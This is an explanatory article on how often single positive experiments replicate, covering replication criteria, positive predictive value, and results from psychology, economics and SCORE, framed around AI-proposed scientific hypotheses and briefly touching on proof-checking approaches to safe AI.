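# How often a single positive experiment holds up, and what that means for AI-generated hypotheses

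## What a single confirmation is and how a replication is judged

AI systems now propose scientific hypotheses, and laboratories test some of them. For example, a system might propose that a drug sold for one disease also kills the cells of a certain tumour. A laboratory takes tumour cells from 40 patients, adds the drug to 20 of the samples, and runs an assay, a standard procedure that here measures how many cells survive. Fewer survive in the treated samples. A research group choosing its next project or a company choosing a drug to develop might then have to decide how much to rely on the hypothesis.

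At that point they have a single confirmation, which is one positive result from one experiment in one laboratory, with no independent repeat. A positive result is one that the experimenters report as showing the predicted effect, usually because it passes a test of statistical significance. Human scientists have published a great many single confirmations, and over the past two decades teams of researchers have repeated batches of them. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* (Heyard, Pawel and colleagues, 2025) covers 49 large projects that repeated earlier experiments or analyses, two thirds of them in the social sciences. The replication rate is the share of attempts to repeat a positive result that succeed, and it is the nearest thing to a measured base rate for the decision about the drug.

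"Hold up" has no single meaning, which is the first obstacle to concluding that the drug has an even chance if half of published results hold up. In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) repeated experiments from prominent cancer papers and found that the success rate for positive effects ranged from 18% to 79% depending on the criterion.

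### Why the check is an experiment and not a proof

Some AI outputs never need an experiment. In 2024, researchers defined a family of approaches they called guaranteed safe AI, which have three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, and a safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

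A related idea is that the AI should not act at all, but hand over a product that a simple program can check. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that finding a proof is much harder than checking one, so a powerful AI can find the proof, and people need to understand only the specification and the checker, which may be a few hundred lines of human-written code. The idea has mainly been tried on software. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI systems could write formally verified code with success rates of 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The checker rejects the failures, so they waste time but don't make the accepted code less trustworthy. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes the same point about products such as scripts that generate the shape of a machine part, which are hard to write but whose geometry a program can measure. If the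 checker is sound, meaning that everything it accepts meets the specification, the guarantee does not depend on the reliability of the AI that made the product.

The drug hypothesis has no such checker. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, attribute the difference to what makes an answer right. Whether a proof is correct depends only on axioms and definitions, so a program can check it with certainty in a finite number of steps. What a drug does to tumour cells is a fact about the world that cannot be derived from axioms and definitions alone. A proof checker therefore gives the same output every time it runs on the same proof, while an assay can come out positive on one run and negative on the next because the cells or the batch of drug differ, or by chance.

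*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) objected to proof-based safety schemes on the grounds that nobody knows how to formally verify almost any of the outputs people want from a powerful AI. Mathematics and software now look like large exceptions, but biology, medicine and the social sciences still seem to depend on experiments. The guaranteed safe AI proposal also depends partly on experiments, because its proofs hold relative to a world model, and whether that model is accurate is an empirical question.

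### What one experiment reports

The drug experiment, with some invented numbers, is enough to introduce the basic statistics.

An effect size measures how large an effect is in units that allow comparison between experiments. A common one is the standardized difference, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a sample from its own group's average. If the drug reduces cell survival by a standardized difference of 0.80, average survival in the treated samples is 0.80 standard deviations below the average in the untreated ones. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, though laboratory effects on cells are often much larger than 0.8.

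The figure of 0.80 is an estimate from 40 samples, and another 40 would have given a different one. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating meta-analysis as a replication success measure*, give the usual formula for the variance of a standardized difference $d$ between groups of size $n_1$ and $n_2$:

$$V = \frac{n_1+n_2}{n_1 n_2} + \frac{d^2}{2(n_1+n_2)}$$

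With $d = 0.80$ and 20 samples per group, $V$ is 0.100 + 0.008 = 0.108. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.33. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 0.16 to 1.44. If the laboratory repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided chance was the only source of error.

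The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the drug does nothing. Here it is about 0.015. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, or equivalently when the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. This threshold sets the nominal false-positive rate, the probability of a positive result when the effect is absent, at 5%. Because the calculation assumes that the drug does nothing, a p-value of 0.015 does not mean there is a 1.5% chance that the drug does nothing, though people often read it that way.

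Power is the probability that an experiment gives a positive result if the effect is real and of a stated size, so the same experiment has different power for different effect sizes. With 20 samples per group, the laboratory had about a 70% chance of a significant result if the true effect is 0.80, but only about a 20% chance if it is 0.35.

### Reproduction, robustness and replication

"Repeating a study" can mean at least three activities, and scientists have used the terms for them loosely. The most careful recent usage comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme in which 865 researchers assessed claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The definitions below follow the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

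Reproduction means running the same analysis on the same data. For the drug, someone would redo the laboratory's calculation on its 40 measurements. Even this does not always give the same result. Of 143 papers that SCORE teams tested, 74% reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely.

Robustness is whether a result holds up under other reasonable analyses of the same data. A second analyst might leave out two samples that looked contaminated, or compare medians where the laboratory compared averages. SCORE gave each of 100 papers to at least five independent analysts. Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original paper, but only 34% came within a narrow tolerance of the original effect size.

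Replication means testing the same question with new data, from fresh cells or a new run of the assay, preferably collected by different researchers. Unlike reanalysis, it can show whether the result from the first 40 samples was a fluke, since a chance pattern stays in the data however often people reanalyse them.

The older literature uses these words in place of one another. The Center for Open Science acknowledges in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) that its own "Reproducibility Projects" collected new data, which makes them replication projects in current terms. It now uses "repeatability" to cover all three checks. Heyard and colleagues follow another glossary, in which "reproducibility" means how far a study's results agree with those of its replications.

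### Seven criteria and one pair of experiments

Suppose a second laboratory replicates the drug experiment with 80 treated and 80 untreated samples and finds a standardized difference of 0.35. The same formula gives a standard error of 0.16, a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.66 and a p-value of about 0.03. The drug again kills cells, but the effect is less than half as large as before, so whether the result replicated depends on the criterion used.

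Researchers have not agreed on how to judge whether a replication succeeded. Heyard and colleagues found 50 metrics in the literature and concluded that each addresses a distinct question. Only eight of the 49 projects in their review relied on a single metric. The seven criteria in the table below cover most of what the large replication projects report.

| Criterion | The replication succeeds if | The invented pair | Outcome |
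|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | both effects point the same way | 0.80 and 0.35, both reductions in survival | Success |
| Significant in the same direction | the replication alone is significant and points the original's way | p about 0.03 | Success |
| Original inside the replication's confidence interval | the interval around the replication contains the original estimate | 0.80 is outside 0.04 to 0.66 | Failure |
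| Replication inside the original's confidence interval | the interval around the original contains the replication estimate | 0.35 is inside 0.16 to 1.44 | Success |
| Prediction interval | the replication estimate falls where the original, allowing for chance in both studies, would lead one to expect it | 0.35 is inside 0.08 to 1.52 | Success |
| Combined analysis | the pooled estimate from both studies is significant in the original's direction | 0.44, interval 0.15 to 0.72 | Success |
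| Relative effect size | no fixed threshold | 0.35 ÷ 0.80 | 44% of the original |

Agreement in direction is a very weak criterion for replication. Errington and colleagues note that if every original result and every replication were noise, half the pairs would still agree. The lowest rate one would expect is therefore 50%, so 79% is weaker evidence than it seems.

Significance in the same direction is much stricter. If the drug does nothing, a replication has only a 2.5% chance of being significant in the original's direction. The Center for Open Science calls this the most common criterion. It is appealing because it holds the replication to the standard that made the original publishable. But the result depends on the size of the replication as well as on the drug. A small replication will often miss a real effect, and a huge one will reach significance even when the effect is too small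 to matter. The criterion also puts a sharp cutoff on a continuous scale, so a p-value of 0.049 counts as a success and 0.051 as a failure.

Replication teams usually answer the criticism that they missed a real effect by reporting high power. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect size, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). But power is lower if the true effect is smaller than the original estimate. In the invented pair, 80 samples per group give more than 99% power if the true effect is 0.80 and only about 60% if it is 0.35. A non-significant replication would have been strong evidence against an effect of 0.80 but rather weak evidence against a smaller one.

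Checking whether the original estimate lies inside the replication's confidence interval concerns the size of the effect rather than whether there is one. But the check treats 0.80 as exact, although the first laboratory's own interval runs from 0.16 to 1.44. Heyard and colleagues point out that this ignores sampling error in one of the two studies. Perversely, a larger and better replication is less likely to pass, because its narrower interval is less likely to contain the original estimate, which has its own sampling error. van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, advise against using the criterion at all.

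This criterion and significance can easily disagree. If the second laboratory had tested only 30 samples per group and found the same estimate of 0.35, its confidence interval would run from −0.16 to 0.86. The pair would then fail on significance and pass on the replication's confidence interval, the reverse of the results in the table, even though neither estimate has changed.

The reverse check, whether the replication's estimate falls inside the original study's interval, is easier to pass when the original is the smaller study, as it usually is. This check also ignores sampling error, but in the replication's estimate rather than the original's.

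A prediction interval fixes this by adding the two variances. For the pair, 0.108 + 0.025 = 0.133, whose square root is 0.365, so the interval is 0.80 plus or minus 0.72. A replication outside it differs from the original by more than chance should produce. Van Aert and colleagues explain that, with one original and one replication, checking the interval is equivalent to a standard test of whether the two studies have the same true effect, and that no other unbiased test of that hypothesis has more power if its assumptions hold. It is probably the best way to judge whether two results are compatible, but compatibility can be an easy standard to meet.

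### Why imprecise originals are hard to contradict

The original study contributed 0.108 of the 0.133 in that sum. Even if the second laboratory had tested a million samples, the prediction interval would have shrunk only to the original study's own confidence interval, 0.16 to 1.44. A true effect of 0.20, a quarter of what the first laboratory reported, would therefore still count as a success, no matter how many more samples the second laboratory tested.

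The prediction-interval criterion makes weak original results harder to contradict. Suppose an original experiment with 10 samples per group gives an estimate of 0.95, which is only just significant. For a replication with 80 per group, the prediction interval runs from about −0.03 to 1.93, so a replication that found no effect at all would still count as a success. Errington and colleagues call this somewhat ironic. By contrast, if the original laboratory in the earlier example had reported its estimate of 0.80 from 200 samples per group, the interval would have been 0.43 to 1.17, and the same replication estimate of 0.35 would have failed.

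Someone relying on a single confirmation should check the width of the first interval before asking whether later evidence agrees with it, because a result compatible with almost any effect predicts very little.

### Pooling the two studies, and comparing their sizes

Combined analysis, or meta-analysis, gives up on comparing the studies and asks what they show together. The standard version weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

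$$M = \frac{M_o/V_o + M_r/V_r}{1/V_o + 1/V_r}$$

Here $M_o$ and $M_r$ are the original and replication estimates, and $V_o$ and $V_r$ their variances. The replication in the invented pair gets about four times the weight of the original, which pulls the pooled estimate down to 0.44. This is a more sensible estimate of the drug's effect than 0.80.

Pooling is much less sensible as a criterion of success, because the original result counts towards its own confirmation. Muradchanian and colleagues used original studies from SCORE and an earlier psychology project to work out how large a replication's effect would have to be for the pooled result to be significant. In many cases the replication would have counted as a success whatever its result. In the invented pair, a replication estimate of 0.16, nowhere near significant on its own, would have been enough to make the pooled result significant.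 If the original had used 40 samples per group instead of 20, the replication estimate would have needed to be only 0.01.

Any exaggeration in the original also inflates the pooled estimate. Replication projects mostly pick significant originals, and a study of a small or absent effect reaches significance only when chance has inflated its estimate. Van Aert and colleagues calculated that, for studies of the sizes found in SCORE, ordinary pooling overestimated a true effect of zero by up to 0.08 on the correlation scale, where 0.1 counts as a small effect. Methods that correct for the selection of significant originals were close to unbiased.

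Relative effect size has no threshold for success, so it doesn't produce a replication rate by itself. Projects use it to report how much smaller the replication effects are on average, and to count how many replications found a larger effect than the original. If the original estimates were unbiased, about 50% of replications would find a larger effect, which Errington and colleagues give as the best possible score. A lower percentage across many pairs is a sign that the originals overstated their effects, but a smaller effect in one pair could easily be chance. Still, for the person deciding about the drug, "44% of the original" is arguably more useful than any of the yes-or-no verdicts, since a drug that works half as well as first reported may need a dose that patients cannot tolerate.

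### How much one pair can settle

One original study and one replication often hold too little information for a reliable verdict, according to the best available calculation, by van Aert and colleagues. They tested criteria for judging replications under conditions modelled on SCORE, where the median original had 218 participants and the median replication 556, far more than most laboratory experiments use. For a true correlation of 0.1, checking whether the two studies agreed in direction and significance worked well only once the replication had about 2,200 participants. The methods that compare effect sizes generally needed both studies to be large.

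This is a reason to give more weight to rates across many pairs than to any one result, while noting which criterion produced each rate. Significance in the same direction has the flaws described above, but it allows the widest comparison between fields because so many projects report it.

None of the seven criteria measures the probability that the hypothesis is true. A second laboratory that copies the first one's method also copies any flaw in it, and Errington and colleagues stress that a finding can be both replicable and invalid. The criteria also leave out how plausible the drug hypothesis was before anyone tested it, and the probability that a positive result is true depends heavily on that plausibility.

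## How to compute the chance that a positive result is true

Suppose laboratories test 1,000 hypotheses like the one about the drug, and 100 of them are true. The prior, which is the probability before the experiment that a hypothesis is true, is then 10%. If each experiment has 80% power, 80 of the true hypotheses give a positive result. If the false-positive rate is 5%, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also give a positive result. Of these 125 positive results, 80, or 64%, come from true hypotheses. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV.

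The answer changes a great deal with the prior:

| Prior | True hypotheses in 1,000 | True positives | False positives | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| 10% | 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 50% | 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |

The experiments in all three rows are equally good. In the first row, false hypotheses are so common that the 5% that test positive outnumber the 80% of true hypotheses that test positive by about six to one.

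The calculation is the same as for a medical test, where people also tend to forget the prior. Autzen (2022), in *Is the replication crisis a base-rate fallacy?*, gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that detects 97% of cases but wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

The term "false positive rate" can be confusing because some papers, including *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026), use it for the share of positive results that are false, rather than the share of false hypotheses that give a positive result. In the middle row, 36% of the positive results are false, although only 5% of the false hypotheses gave a positive result.

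### The formula and the likelihood ratio

Let $\pi$ be the prior, $1-\beta$ the power and $\alpha$ the false-positive rate. Then

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\pi(1-\beta)}{\pi(1-\beta) + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

The top of the fraction is the share of all hypotheses that are true and give a positive result. The bottom is the share that give a positive result, whether true or false. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

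The formula is easier to use with odds, as Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, pointed out. Odds compare the number of true hypotheses with the number of false ones, so a prior of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form,

$$\frac{\text{PPV}}{1-\text{PPV}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is power divided by the false-positive rate. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, it is 16. A positive result therefore turns odds of 1 to 9 into 16 to 9, so the chance that the result is true is 16 out of 25, or 64%.

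For the drug experiment with 20 samples per group, the ratio is 14 if the true effect is 0.80 (70% power) and 4 if it is 0.35 (20% power). With a prior of 10%, the PPV is 61% for the larger effect and 31% for the smaller one. So a positive result from a small experiment is weaker evidence for a modest effect than for a large one, even at the same p-value.

Adding samples raises power, but power cannot exceed 100%, so with a 5% false-positive rate the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 20. At a prior of 10%, no sample size can therefore raise the PPV above 69%, a limit that Pollanen (2026) emphasizes in *The Certainty Bound*. To raise it further, a laboratory can require a smaller p-value or repeat the experiment. A second positive result with a ratio of 16 multiplies the odds again, to 256 to 9, or a PPV of 97%, if the errors in the two experiments are independent.

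The PPV for a whole field can be a poor guide to any particular hypothesis, because priors can vary widely within the field. Pollanen describes a field in which half the hypotheses have a prior of 2% and half a prior of 18%, for an average of 10%. With a ratio of 16, positive results are true 25% of the time in the first group and 78% in the second. Across both groups, 64% of positive results are true, the same as if every hypothesis had a prior of 10%. Pollanen instead averages the two groups' percentages to get 51%, and concludes that mixing makes a field less reliable. That average gives the groups equal weight, even though the second produces nearly three times as many positive results.

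### Ioannidis's bias term

The best-known use of the formula is by Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, who added a term for bias. He defined bias, $u$, as the proportion of analyses that should not have produced a positive result but that researchers report as positive anyway. The causes include poor design, selective reporting and outright manipulation. The likelihood ratio becomes

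$$\frac{(1-\beta) + u\beta}{\alpha + u(1-\alpha)}$$

Among the 1,000 hypotheses with a prior of 10%, a $u$ of 10% turns about 86 of the 855 negative results for false hypotheses into positives, which brings the false positives to about 131. Bias also turns 2 of the 20 negative results for true hypotheses into positives. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 5.7 and the PPV from 64% to 39%.

Ioannidis then assumed values for the prior, power and bias of several types of study, and concluded that a PPV above 50% is "quite difficult to get". A large randomized trial with a prior of 50% and 10% bias had a PPV of 85%, but most of the other types were below 50%.

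Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Assessing the unreliability of the medical literature*, objected that this model weakens the evidence twice. First, it treats every significant result alike, so a p-value of 0.0001 counts for no more than one of 0.04. They calculated that a one-sided p-value of exactly 0.001 has a likelihood ratio of 99 for a hypothesis the study had 80% power to detect, but the model uses a ratio of 16. The bias term then cuts that 16 to 2.6 if bias is 30%.

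They also argued that this term in Ioannidis's model applies the same penalty to practices that do very different amounts of harm. In their example, a trial of a heart drug finds no significant effect on deaths but a strong effect on heart function. Researchers who play up the heart function result may mislead careless readers, but the evidence for that result is as good as it looks. Researchers who manipulate the data on deaths create the appearance of evidence that doesn't exist.

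With evidence this weak, the conclusion depends mostly on the priors. Goodman and Greenland noticed that in Ioannidis's table, only the types of study he had assigned a prior of at least 50% reached a PPV of 50%. They called the claim that most findings are false "as yet unproven".

Ioannidis (2007) replied in a letter that his equations work with any significance threshold, and that ignoring bias doesn't remove it. Even with 100% power and no chance false positives, the PPV is only $R/(R+u)$, where $R$ is the prior odds and $u$ is the bias. With a prior probability of 10% and 10% bias, that is 53%.

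The exchange did not undermine the formula, since both sides used it. Goodman and Greenland also agreed that the medical literature contains more false findings than many people suspect, and that statistical significance alone cannot make an implausible hypothesis plausible. But they seem right that Ioannidis had not proved the claim in his title. A proof would need measured values for the prior and the bias, and he had assumed both.

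They also corrected the claim that a positive result is less likely to be true when many teams work on the same question. If ten teams test the drug, the PPV of one team's result, taken alone, is the same as before. Knowing only that at least one of the ten got a positive result is weaker evidence that the drug works, because with enough teams that will probably happen whether or not it does.

### Why p = 0.05 does not mean a 5% chance of error

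In the example with a prior of 10%, 5% of the false hypotheses gave a positive result, but 36% of the positive results were errors. The two percentages differ because they are shares of different groups. Calculating the second from the first requires the prior and the power, and the p-value contains neither.

The chance of error is even higher for a p-value of exactly 0.05. The ratio of 16 applies to all results at or below the threshold, many of which are far below it. Goodman and Greenland put the ratio for a one-sided p-value of exactly 0.05 at only 2.7. That raises a prior of 50% to 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of error, and raises a prior of 10% to only 23%.

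The common misreading of the p-value is correct in a special case. Senn (2002) explains in *A comment on replication, p-values and evidence* that if every possible effect, helpful or harmful, was equally plausible beforehand, the one-sided p-value equals the probability that the treatment is worse than the alternative. He adds that this assumption is rarely appropriate.

Senn uses an example of two people to show how much depends on the prior. Both give a treatment a 50% chance of being beneficial, and they agree on how large the benefit would be. If the treatment doesn't help, the pessimist thinks it may do harm, while the optimist thinks it has no effect. A trial then gives a marginally positive result. The pessimist may now be 95% sure that the treatment works, because a harmful treatment would rarely produce that result. The optimist may be 95% sure that it is useless, because a treatment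 with no effect is more likely to show a small apparent benefit than one with the large benefit they agreed on.

### How often a just-significant result is significant again

Steven Goodman calculated in 1992 that if a laboratory gets a p-value of exactly 0.05 and repeats the experiment with the same number of samples, the chance of a second significant result is 50%. His calculation uses a prior that treats all effect sizes as equally plausible. The best guess of the true effect is then the observed one, which lies exactly on the significance threshold, so the repeat is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it.

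Goodman took this as a sign that p-values overstate the evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Senn accepted the calculation but disagreed with Goodman's conclusion, because the chance of a significant repeat depends on the size of the next experiment, which cannot change what the first one showed. He argued that a long series of trials would be convincing evidence that a treatment works even if only half of them were significant. He also thought the modest figure was desirable, because if one low p-value practically guaranteed another, researchers could count the evidence from the second trial before running it.

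In practice, a result with a p-value of 0.05 usually has less than a 50% chance of being significant in the same direction in a repeat of the same size. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated the sizes of the true effects in three sets of published experiments. They put this chance at 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% for social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*. Many true effects in these fields are small, so a result that only just reaches the threshold usually got there partly by luck. In economics, the original result would need a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80% chance. The estimates deserve some trust because the same model, adjusted for the sample sizes used, predicted the outcomes of 70 real replications slightly better than markets in which researchers bet on them.

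Small real effects fail to repeat most of the time, so a 25% chance of repeating does not mean that 75% of such results are false. Vu and Faridani call an effect "near null" if a repeat of the same size would have less than a 5% chance of detecting it in the right direction. In economics, a result with a p-value of 0.05 has a 16% chance of being near null. A successful repeat lowers that chance to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%, so one failed repeat of a small experiment is a poor reason to abandon a hypothesis.

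### From a replication rate to a PPV

If other laboratories repeat all 125 positive results from the example with a 10% prior, and their experiments have 90% power, 72 of the 80 true positives will replicate. Each of the 45 false positives has a 2.5% chance of replicating, so about one of them will too. The replication rate is then 73 out of 125, or about 58.5%, although 64% of the 125 hypotheses are true.

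With $P_r$ for the power of the replications, the replication rate $R_{rep}$ is

$$R_{rep} = \text{PPV} \times P_r + (1-\text{PPV}) \times 0.025$$

and solving for the PPV gives

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{R_{rep} - 0.025}{P_r - 0.025}$$

With a replication rate of 58.5% and power of 90%, the formula gives the 64%. *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* (Ingre and Nilsonne, 2018) also uses 0.025. Pollanen uses 0.05, which also counts significant results in the wrong direction as successes, but the difference is small.

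People sometimes skip the conversion. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, a commentary on the cancer project, defined the PPV as the share of results that replicated, which gave 47%. That is right only if every real effect replicates and no false one does.

The conversion treats every effect as either present or absent. But a drug that lowers cell survival by a hundredth of a standard deviation has an effect, and that effect would almost never replicate. Ingre and Nilsonne acknowledge that if no effect is ever exactly zero, every hypothesis that there is some effect is true, so the prior is a meaningless 100%. They consider exact zeros reasonable in randomized experiments. In other studies, someone has to choose the smallest effect that counts, and the PPV depends on that choice. The effects that count also differ in size, so $P_r$ has to be the average power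 across all the true positives.

The formula also assumes that errors in the original experiment and the replication are independent. If both laboratories use an assay with the same flaw, more than 2.5% of the false positives will replicate, and the inferred PPV will be too high.

### What happens when the replications have less power than claimed

The hardest number to know is the power of the replications, because it depends on the true effect sizes. The table shows the inferred PPV for two replication rates:

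| Power of the replications | PPV if 36% replicate | PPV if 50% replicate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 51% |
| 80% | 43% | 61% |
| 67% | 52% | 74% |
| 50% | 71% | 100% |

Anyone who overstates the power reads the wrong row of the table and infers too low a PPV, because some of the failures they attribute to false hypotheses are real effects that the replications missed.

The stated power of a replication is usually too high. Replication teams usually aim for a target such as 90% power to detect the effect that the original study reported, which tends to be inflated. Vu (2023), in *Why Are Replication Rates So Low?*, showed that actual power falls below the target on average even when the original estimates are unbiased. This happens because an estimate that is too high by chance leads to a small replication, which can lose a lot of power, while one that is too low leads to a large replication,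 which can gain at most ten percentage points. Micheloud and Held (2022), in *Power Calculations for Replication Studies*, therefore recommend power calculations that account for the uncertainty of the original estimate.

The 36% column uses the replication rate from a large project in psychology. Ingre and Nilsonne assumed that the replications, being somewhat larger, had 6 to 10 percentage points more power than the originals, rather than relying on the power the project had aimed for. They then looked for combinations of prior and power that would produce 36%. With a prior of 10%, the replications had 67% power and the PPV was 52%. Priors between 5% and 20% gave PPVs between 42% and 62%. Pollanen also assumed a prior of 10% but put the power of the originals at 35% and of the replications at 75%. These values fit the 36% equally well but give a PPV of 44%. Calculating the PPV from a replication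 rate therefore requires knowing the replications' power, and calculating the prior also requires knowing the power and false-positive rate of the original experiments.

A replication rate of 50% fits both the top and bottom rows. Either about half the positive results are false and the replications detect nearly all the real effects, or every positive result is true and the replications miss half of them. Replication Index's *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences* tries to distinguish between such possibilities using the strength of the original evidence. From 222 significant results in two large projects, it estimates that at most 6% were false positives, with an upper confidence limit of 26%. Only about 43% of the results replicated, though, while the same model predicted that 68% would in exact repeats with the original sample sizes. The model is therefore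 missing some cause of failure, and 6% may be too low.

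## Replication rates in psychology, economics and other social sciences

The 36% replication rate in psychology comes from *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which reports on a project that repeated studies published in three journals in 2008. One journal covered all of psychology, one covered social psychology, and one covered cognitive psychology, which deals with subjects such as memory and language. Together they published 488 articles that year. The organizers offered 158 of these to research teams in small batches, which left the teams less room to choose the studies they preferred, and the teams completed 100 replications.

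About three quarters of the articles described more than one experiment. Because the first experiment is often only a preliminary demonstration, the teams normally repeated the last one and tested one key result from it. They used the original materials where they could get them, sent their plans to the original authors for comment and registered the plans publicly before collecting data.

Of the 100 original results, 97 were positive, but only 35 of those 97 (36%, 95% confidence interval 27% to 46%) were significant in the same direction when repeated. The replications had 92% power on average to detect the original effects, so about 89 should have succeeded if every original result had been true and accurately measured. The average effect also fell from 0.40 to 0.20 on the correlation scale, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

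Other criteria gave higher rates. The teams judged that 39% of the results had replicated. The original estimate was inside the replication's confidence interval for 47%, and combining the original and replication results gave a significant effect for 68% of the pairs.

Low power probably doesn't explain most of the failures. If an effect is absent, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, whereas real effects that a replication narrowly misses tend to give p-values not far above 0.05. The p-values of the failed replications were spread fairly evenly across the range, with just enough excess at the low end to suggest that the teams had missed at least one real effect.

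### Whether the replications were close enough to the originals

A replication can also fail because it differs from the original experiment in some way that matters. Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues made this argument against the psychology project in 2016, and concluded that its data were consistent with a high replication rate. One of their examples was a study of Americans' attitudes towards African Americans, which a team had repeated with Italians. They also reported that about 60% of replications succeeded when the original authors had endorsed the plan beforehand, compared with about 15% of the rest.

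Members of the collaboration replied that this comparison could not show that poor plans had caused the failures. Authors who doubt their own result, for instance, may be less willing to endorse a plan to test it. They thought the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions but did not yet justify either. A later project, Many Labs 5, reran ten of the disputed replications with plans that experts had reviewed. The changes made little difference, which seems to support the collaboration on this point.

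The earlier Many Labs projects had many laboratories run the same short experiments to study how the laboratories differed. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) counts 29 successful replications among the 51 effects in Many Labs 1 to 3, or 57%. The combined samples were very large, so low power can explain few of the 22 failures. The organizers picked well-known effects that a simple comparison of two conditions could test, which may explain why the rate is higher than 36%.

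Boyce and colleagues asked how often a graduate student with little time and money can repeat a published result well enough to build on it. Between 2011 and 2022, students on a ten-week methods course at Stanford University ran 176 replications, mostly of psychology experiments they had chosen themselves. Two raters scored how well each replication matched the original pattern of results, and the average score was 49%. Raters could take several outcomes into account, so this measure differs slightly from the share of significant results.

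At the median, the students' samples were 86% as large as the original ones, and about half of the replications moved an in-person experiment online. The median standardized difference fell from 0.61 in the originals to 0.28 in the replications. Among the replications with the top score, though, it was 0.92 in the originals and 0.89 in the replications, so the students mostly confirmed large effects. Someone who reads a paper and wants to use its result is probably in a position more like the students' than like that of a well-funded replication team.

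### Experiments in economics and in leading science journals

Laboratory experiments in economics, in which participants typically trade or play games for real money, have replicated somewhat more often than psychology studies. In 2016, Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 of them from two leading economics journals, with at least 90% power to detect the original effects. Eleven replicated, or 61%. By the more lenient criterion of pooling, the number was 14, or 78%, as Muradchanian and colleagues note. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence interval around the 61% is wide, running from about 36% to 83%, and its lower end reaches the rate in psychology.

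In 2018, Camerer and a larger group repeated 21 social science experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*. According to Boyce and colleagues, these were all the experiments from 2010 to 2015 that were feasible to repeat. If a first attempt failed, the group collected more data until it had 90% power to detect an effect half as large as the original. Thirteen of the 21 experiments (62%) replicated.

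In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) identified 41 suitable experiments that were run on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* from 2015 to 2018. They let other researchers bet on which would replicate, then repeated the 12 with the best odds of replicating, the 12 with the worst odds and two chosen at random. The replications had an average of 1,018 participants, compared with 292 in the originals, and 90% power to detect an effect two thirds the size of the original. Fourteen of the 26 (54%) replicated, with a confidence interval from 33% to 73%.

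These results are relevant to Gilbert's objection because the replications used the same website as the originals and the same rules about who could take part, and at least one original author of every study gave feedback on the plan. Almost half of the results still failed to replicate. Changes over time remain a possible explanation, because the website's users may have changed and the replications took place after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

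The replication effects averaged 45% of the original size, with about 70% for the 14 results that replicated and about 3% for the 12 that failed. Holzmeister and colleagues point out a similar split in the *Nature* and *Science* project, with 73% for the successes and 0.3% for the failures. *Pandora's Box* gives 75% and close to zero for the three earlier projects, which covered psychology, economics, and papers in *Nature* and *Science*.

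Unlike a replication rate alone, this split helps to show whether the failures come from false results or from real effects that the replications missed. Most of the failures in these projects were probably not real effects that were merely smaller than reported, because many such effects would have raised the failures' average effect clearly above zero. But an effect that existed only under the original conditions would also have vanished in the replications, so the split does not prove that the original results were flukes.

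The overall replication rate in the online experiments stayed between 54% and 62% under every criterion, but the verdicts on individual results varied more. Switching to the prediction-interval criterion raised the number of successful replications only from 14 to 15, yet four successes became failures and five failures became successes.

### SCORE, the broadest estimate

SCORE is the best current source for a general replication rate in the social sciences, because it covered the widest range of fields and started from a random sample. According to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the organizers drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals, with each journal and each year from 2009 to 2018 represented. They identified a positive claim in each paper and made 1,500 of the papers eligible for replication. After that, selection was no longer random, because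 it depended on finding a team with the expertise, money and interest to repeat a given study. Teams started on 198 papers and finished 164, from 54 journals. These covered 274 claims, since some papers had more than one.

The teams collected new data for 98 of the papers. For the other 66, they found existing data that the original researchers had not used, which is often the only option for claims about subjects such as firms or national economies. Independent reviewers checked each plan in advance, and so did an original author if one agreed.

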